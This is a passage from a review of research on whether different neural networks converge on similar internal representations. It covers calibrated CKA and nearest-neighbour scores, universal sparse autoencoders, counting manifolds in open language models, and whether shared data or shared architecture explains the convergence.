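CKA between unrelated networks rises with their width for a simple reason. Take one neuron from each of two such networks, both with variance 1. Over $n$ inputs, their measured covariance won't be exactly zero. Its expected square is $1/(n-1)$. CKA adds up these squares over all pairs of neurons, so for networks with $d_x$ and $d_y$ neurons the expected total is

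$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

The denominator of CKA grows too, but not fast enough to cancel this. For two networks of equal width $d$ whose neurons vary independently, the chance score is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With $n = 1{,}024$ inputs, that is 0.16 for 192 neurons and 0.89 for 8,192, roughly the range of widths in the experiment. Neurons in real networks are correlated, so the true effect is smaller, but the chance score still rises with width.

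The neighbour score avoids this problem. If the lists are unrelated, each entry on one list has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of appearing on the other, whatever the width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%.

Searching over layers further increases either score. An upper bound on this increase grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of layer pairs, so going from 144 pairs to 2,304 raises the bound by only about a quarter. But the increase in score adds to the effect of width, and deeper networks tend to be wider.

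Gröger and colleagues remove both effects by shuffling the captions many times and repeating the search over layers each time. Each network keeps its own geometry, so any agreement that remains is due to chance. The threshold $t$ is the score that only 5% of results exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - t}{1 - t},\; 0\right)$$

If the raw score is 0.5 and the threshold 0.4, the calibrated score is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. A perfect match still scores 1.

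Calibration reduced the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch left after rotating one set of points onto the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The results for video models were similar, although agreement on neighbours rose clearly only with the larger video encoders.

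With a correlation of 0.45, some global trend may remain. Gröger and colleagues nevertheless conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other and not on a common global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one and compatible with it, since networks with the same global geometry would also have the same neighbours for each input. The correction affects later work more than the original paper, because Huh and colleagues had found only a very weak trend with CKA, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*.

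### Relations without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA differs from the neighbour score in two ways. It covers all pairs of inputs instead of only close ones, and it compares how similar inputs are instead of which inputs are neighbours. Either difference could explain why only the neighbour score still shows agreement between models after calibration.

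To separate them, You and colleagues needed a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores distances. They built each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every point, and scored two networks by the share of links their trees have in common. In the table of six animals, both trees link the animals in a chain from owl to sparrow, robin, trout, salmon and cod, so the score is 1 although the lengths of the links differ widely.

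On the same 204 pairs of models, every pair exceeded chance on both the neighbour score and the tree score, and both generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then made each shared link count for less when the networks disagreed about its length. The weight is

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the lengths, each divided by a typical large distance in its own network, and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. At $\tau = 1$, a link that is twice as long in one network counts half. At $\tau = 0.1$, it counts about a thousandth.

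| Strictness | Share of neighbour score left | Share of tree score left |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 1$ | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The fall follows from the formula, but the rise with model size also flattened for both scores, and that matters more. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs belong together, near and far, but much less on the distances between them.

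Their evidence for long-range agreement is less independent of the neighbour score than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In the example, only the link between robin and trout joins the two groups. Across the 204 pairs, the tree score and the neighbour score had a rank correlation of 0.968, as one would expect if they largely measure the same thing. A score based only on the links between clusters would be a better test of long-range agreement.

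### Why neighbours agree when distances don't

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation based on the linear representation hypothesis. They write the representation of an input $X$ as

$$f(X) = A\,(Z \odot M) + \eta$$

Here $Z$ is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes $X$ has, and only $Z$ is the same for every network. The list $M$ gives the strengths of those attributes, $\odot$ multiplies $Z$ and $M$ entry by entry, $A$ holds one direction per attribute, and $\eta$ is noise.

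Suppose an owl is an animal, a bird and nocturnal, a sparrow is an animal, a bird and brown, and a trout is an animal, a fish and spotted. If a network gives every attribute a strength of 1 and its own perpendicular direction, the cosine similarity is 0.67 between owl and sparrow and 0.33 between owl and trout. If another network doubles the strength of "bird", these similarities become 0.83 and 0.24. The sparrow is the owl's nearest neighbour in both networks, but the similarity values differ.

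Three experiments support parts of this account. Bangachev and colleagues trained SAEs on different models and found that the sparse features usually agreed better across models than the original representations. Subtracting each model's average representation and rescaling the result to a standard length also consistently raised agreement. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words, and the shortfall for rarer words was roughly proportional to one over the square root of their frequency, as with ordinary sampling error.

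They also dispute that width inflates CKA only by chance. A wider network has more room for nearly perpendicular directions, so its attributes interfere less and its similarities depend more on shared attributes. In 30 models, the directions found by SAEs were closer to perpendicular in wider networks. But this effect depends on the correct pairing of inputs, so it should remain after the correction based on shuffled inputs, and most of the trend in CKA did not. Less interference may explain some of the remaining trend.

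Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, question whether agreement between networks shows that they represent reality. They use an old problem from the philosophy of mind. If a horse in poor light triggers the same state as a dog, correlation alone can't settle whether the state represents dogs or things that look like dogs. Two networks that make the same mistake would still agree perfectly. In their view, the evidence supports the more modest conclusion that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Showing what a state represents would require finding out how later parts of the network use it, which no similarity score measures.

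### A difference between families

One small study suggests that architecture affects the structure of a model's representations. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared three models that read text from left to right (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) with the encoder of FLAN-T5, whose attention runs in both directions. In the middle layers, the left-to-right models had a CKA of 0.16 to 0.42 with one another and at most 0.11 with FLAN-T5. Architectural family predicted CKA better than which company had trained the model.

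This finding is fragile. Mutual nearest neighbours did not separate the families, with 0.19 to 0.43 among the left-to-right models and 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5. For one pair, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, Cárdenas Piepereit also measured untrained copies:

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Training seems to destroy almost all the similarity between the two networks, as measured by CKA. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large activations that dominate CKA in the trained models. The untrained networks probably score high because they have hundreds of neurons and the test used only 24 pairs of words. CKA is therefore a poor measure of their similarity here. FLAN-T5 is also the only model of its family in the study, and it was trained differently from the others.

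Cárdenas Piepereit also trained a small network to translate one model's representations into another's. For the left-to-right pairs, the translation picked out the correct one of 20 test questions 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% for FLAN-T5, which is no better than guessing. He then inserted translated representations into a running model to see whether its output moved towards the original question. It did in 23.3% of trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, and in none when he inserted the representation of a different question. It never did for the two pairs that translated into Mistral, although their translations were just as accurate. With 30 trials per pair, the positive result is barely significant. The failures with Mistral show that two networks can have matching representations without one being able to use the other's.

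### One dictionary for several image models

Similarity scores that compare whole representation spaces don't show which features two networks share. Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked in 2015 whether separately trained networks learn the same features, calling this "convergent learning". According to You and colleagues' summary of later work, such networks can share structure, but how much depends on the training conditions and the measure. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues searched different image models for "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same regions of the same pictures. Such searches examine each network separately and then match the results, which takes a lot of computation when there are many networks.

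Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary for several networks from the start. Each network has its own encoder and its own set of directions, but the list of strengths in between is common to all. At each training step, the method picks one network $i$ at random, turns its activations $A^{(i)}$ into strengths $Z$, and uses them to reconstruct the activations of every network:

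$$\text{loss} = \sum_j \left\| A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)} \right\|, \qquad Z = \text{encoder}_i\bigl(A^{(i)}\bigr)$$

If entry 40 of $Z$ responds to dog faces in one network, it reduces the loss most when it also represents dog faces in the other networks.

One study used 6,144 concepts and the last layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. To find concepts common to all three, it counted how often each concept was active in each network and computed the normalized entropy of the three shares. This ranges from 0, when a concept is active in only one network, to 1, when it is equally active in all three. More than 1,000 concepts, or about a sixth, reached the maximum. A second group clustered around 0.6, close to the 0.63 that equal activity in only two networks would give. Few concepts were specific to one network. Those specific to DINOv2 included converging lines of perspective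 and tilted scenes.

Networks can use a concept equally but for different pictures, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often all three networks activated a concept on the same patch. For the hundred or so most important concepts, this happened in 50–80% of the cases in which one network activated the concept. Overall, the figure was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP. They conclude that important concepts tend to be universal, citing a correlation of 0.89 between importance and joint activation among concepts that the networks often activated together. Much of that correlation may come from frequency, because a concept that is active more often scores higher on both measures.

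Training rewards a shared meaning for every concept, so the agreement is partly a product of the method. The comparison with ordinary SAEs, each trained on one network, is more informative. Thasarathan and colleagues matched the directions in the two kinds of dictionary, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. They found matches for 38% of concepts in ViT, 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP, and for none with random directions. This threshold is loose, since it allows angles of up to 60 degrees, but it is far above chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The comparison lacks a baseline from two ordinary SAEs trained on the same network. Rocchi and colleagues reported that small changes in training can produce very different dictionaries, so some of the unmatched concepts may reflect unstable SAEs instead of differences between the networks.

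All three networks are vision transformers, so the result covers different training methods for similar architectures. It leaves open whether a convolutional network would share the same dictionary.

### The counting curve in open models

Researchers have tested the counting curve more widely than any other particular shape. Gurnee and colleagues found it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for it in models anyone can download. They took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them at 150 characters, and checked whether each model predicted a line break where one belonged. They then trained linear probes to read the number of characters since the last break, and ran PCA on the average representation for each count at the layer where the probe did best.

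| Model | Correct line breaks | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not given | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (family) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (family) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

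In models with accurate probes, the counts appeared in order along smooth curves, while the structure in GPT-2 was less coherent. SAEs for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 also contained features that each respond to a limited range of counts, with peaks spread over almost the whole line. In Llama and Gemma 2, the space spanned by the selected features contained most of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues had described this pattern in Claude. Automatically generated labels often did not describe what these features do.

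In the original study, Claude's count was already accurate after the first two layers, but no open model had its best probe there. The open models' probes were also less accurate than Claude's, which scored 0.985. Six components held 95% of the variance in Claude, but three were enough in most of the open models, so the open models' curves seem to ripple less.

How well a probe reads the count is also a poor predictor of how well the model breaks lines. The probe did slightly better on Pythia 160M than on Pythia 410M, yet the larger model got nearly twice as many line breaks right. Gemma 3 4B had the second-worst probe result, although models in its family always scored above 60% on line breaking.

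In the web version of the study, T-Tech, both authors' group, also measured how the curve turns in a plot of the first two components. Llama's curve kept the same direction of rotation for 99% of steps, and the fitted length of a full turn was about 155 characters for Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, close to the line width. PCA would produce something similar from a random walk, so these results don't establish that the representation works like a clock completing one round per line. With the component sizes of a long random walk, the point turns steadily in one direction through about 230 degrees, compared with about 290 for Llama. The reported difference in direction between Gemma 2 (clockwise) and Llama (anticlockwise) is meaningless, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and flipping one reverses the rotation.

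The share of variance is slightly better evidence. Three components of a random walk account for about 83% of its variance. GPT-2 falls below this figure, and the other models are well above it. Sinii and Balagansky do not report results for shuffled counts or untrained networks, either of which would have been a more direct baseline. They reproduced the curve and its features but not the mechanism, because they did not intervene on the representations or look for the attention heads that compare the count with the line width. Sinii's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), an unfinished draft from a month earlier, contains no findings, so the evidence from open models comes from one group.

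### Other ordered quantities

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) tests whether similar curves appear in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B for four other quantities: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in tables and the magnitude of numbers.

The results depended on the quantity. For bracket depth and table columns, a single component explained more than 90% of the variance between averages in all three models. For indentation, the Gemma models needed two or three components. Number magnitude required four or five and showed no clear order, although a probe could partly decode it. Bassi and Tomar suggest that models form simple curves when the current token nearly determines the value, and more complicated shapes when they must combine information from several positions.

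They describe the result for brackets as a replication of the curved manifold, but their own measurements suggest a distinction between outside and inside brackets more than a scale of depth. In Gemma 2 2B, depth 0 had its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. The bracket probe was also at least 99% accurate on its training data but only 53–57% accurate on new data, where guessing would give 9%.

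The models differed more in how their attention heads transform the representations. Bassi and Tomar measured how much a head rearranges the distances between the average points, on a scale where 0 means no rearrangement. For indentation, the highest value was 0.80 in Qwen3 and 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models. Qwen3's heads kept the indentation levels in order, as Claude's heads did with character counts. They also rearranged number magnitudes strongly, but did not preserve their order. Probes decoded indentation about equally well in all three models, so models with similar probe accuracy can compute quite differently.

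Bassi and Tomar also replaced the three main directions of each representation with those of a token that had a different value. Probe accuracy for indentation fell by 49 to 67 percentage points, while replacing three random directions changed almost nothing. Three random directions out of thousands are a weak baseline, however. The test also measures only what a probe can read, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the model's output depends on these directions.

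The evidence for the various structures is uneven:

| Structure | Networks tested | Result | Null comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neighbours | 204 pairs of image and language models | Agreement above chance, rising with ability (Gröger and colleagues) | Good: shuffled pairs and repeated search over layers |
| Shared features | Three vision transformers | About a sixth of concepts used equally by all (Thasarathan and colleagues) | Weak: random directions, and training rewards sharing |
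| Reliance on local shape | Convolutional networks and transformers | Similar after modern training (Burgert and colleagues) | No chance baseline, and training is only partly comparable |
| Part hierarchy | Convolutional networks and transformers | Both combine concepts, but with different patterns of links (Kowal and colleagues) | Weak: random directions |
| Category tree | Word2vec and Gemma 2B | Broad splits before fine ones in both (Nava and Wyart) | Good: shuffled labels |
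| Loop of months | Word vectors and Gemma 2 2B | Calendar order in both (Karkada and colleagues) | Partial: fits a prediction from word counts |
| Counting curve | Seven open language models | Clear in most, weak in GPT-2 (Sinii and Balagansky) | Weak: no shuffled or untrained baseline |
| Other ordered quantities | Two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 | Depends on the quantity and the model (Bassi and Tomar) | Weak: random directions |
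| Class means | Image, sound and language models | Errors come from variation towards a few rival classes (Avidan and colleagues) | Good for the classifier: rotated residuals |

### Training data or architecture

Different networks could develop the same structure because they have similar designs or because they learned from similar data. For trees and loops in language, similar data is the more plausible explanation. Word2vec has no attention and no deep stack of layers, yet its word vectors share both structures with Gemma, and the statistics of word pairs in text predict both structures.

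Evidence on the counting curve also suggests that training data matters. GPT-2 and Pythia are both transformers that predict the next token from left to right. The largest GPT-2 got 19.7% of line breaks right, while Pythia 410M, a smaller model, got 63.8%. Size therefore can't explain the gap. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the composition of the training text and the amount of formatted text in it do, but this remains a guess because they did not train one architecture on both kinds of text. The contrast between Qwen3 and Gemma is harder to interpret. Bassi and Tomar suggest that Qwen3's attention design or its method of encoding positions may be responsible, but the Gemma models also use rotary position encoding, and the two families had different training data.

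For images and captions, every pair of models in the experiment by You and colleagues exceeded chance, including those with DINOv2 and MAE. These two image models learned from pictures alone (MAE by filling in hidden patches), unlike CLIP, which trains on captions, or models trained on ImageNet's labels, which are words. Captions in the training data therefore can't fully explain this result, although pictures and text from the web may still favour the same subjects.

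This comparison can't show that convergence is independent of architecture, because all 17 image models and all 12 language models are transformers. To separate the effects of data and architecture, one could train convolutional networks and transformers on each of two unrelated image collections. If calibrated agreement were higher between networks that share a collection than between networks that share a design, that would favour data as the explanation. The texture experiments of Burgert and colleagues come closest to this test so far. When they suppressed local shape, modern training was enough to bring a ResNet-50 almost level with a vision transformer.
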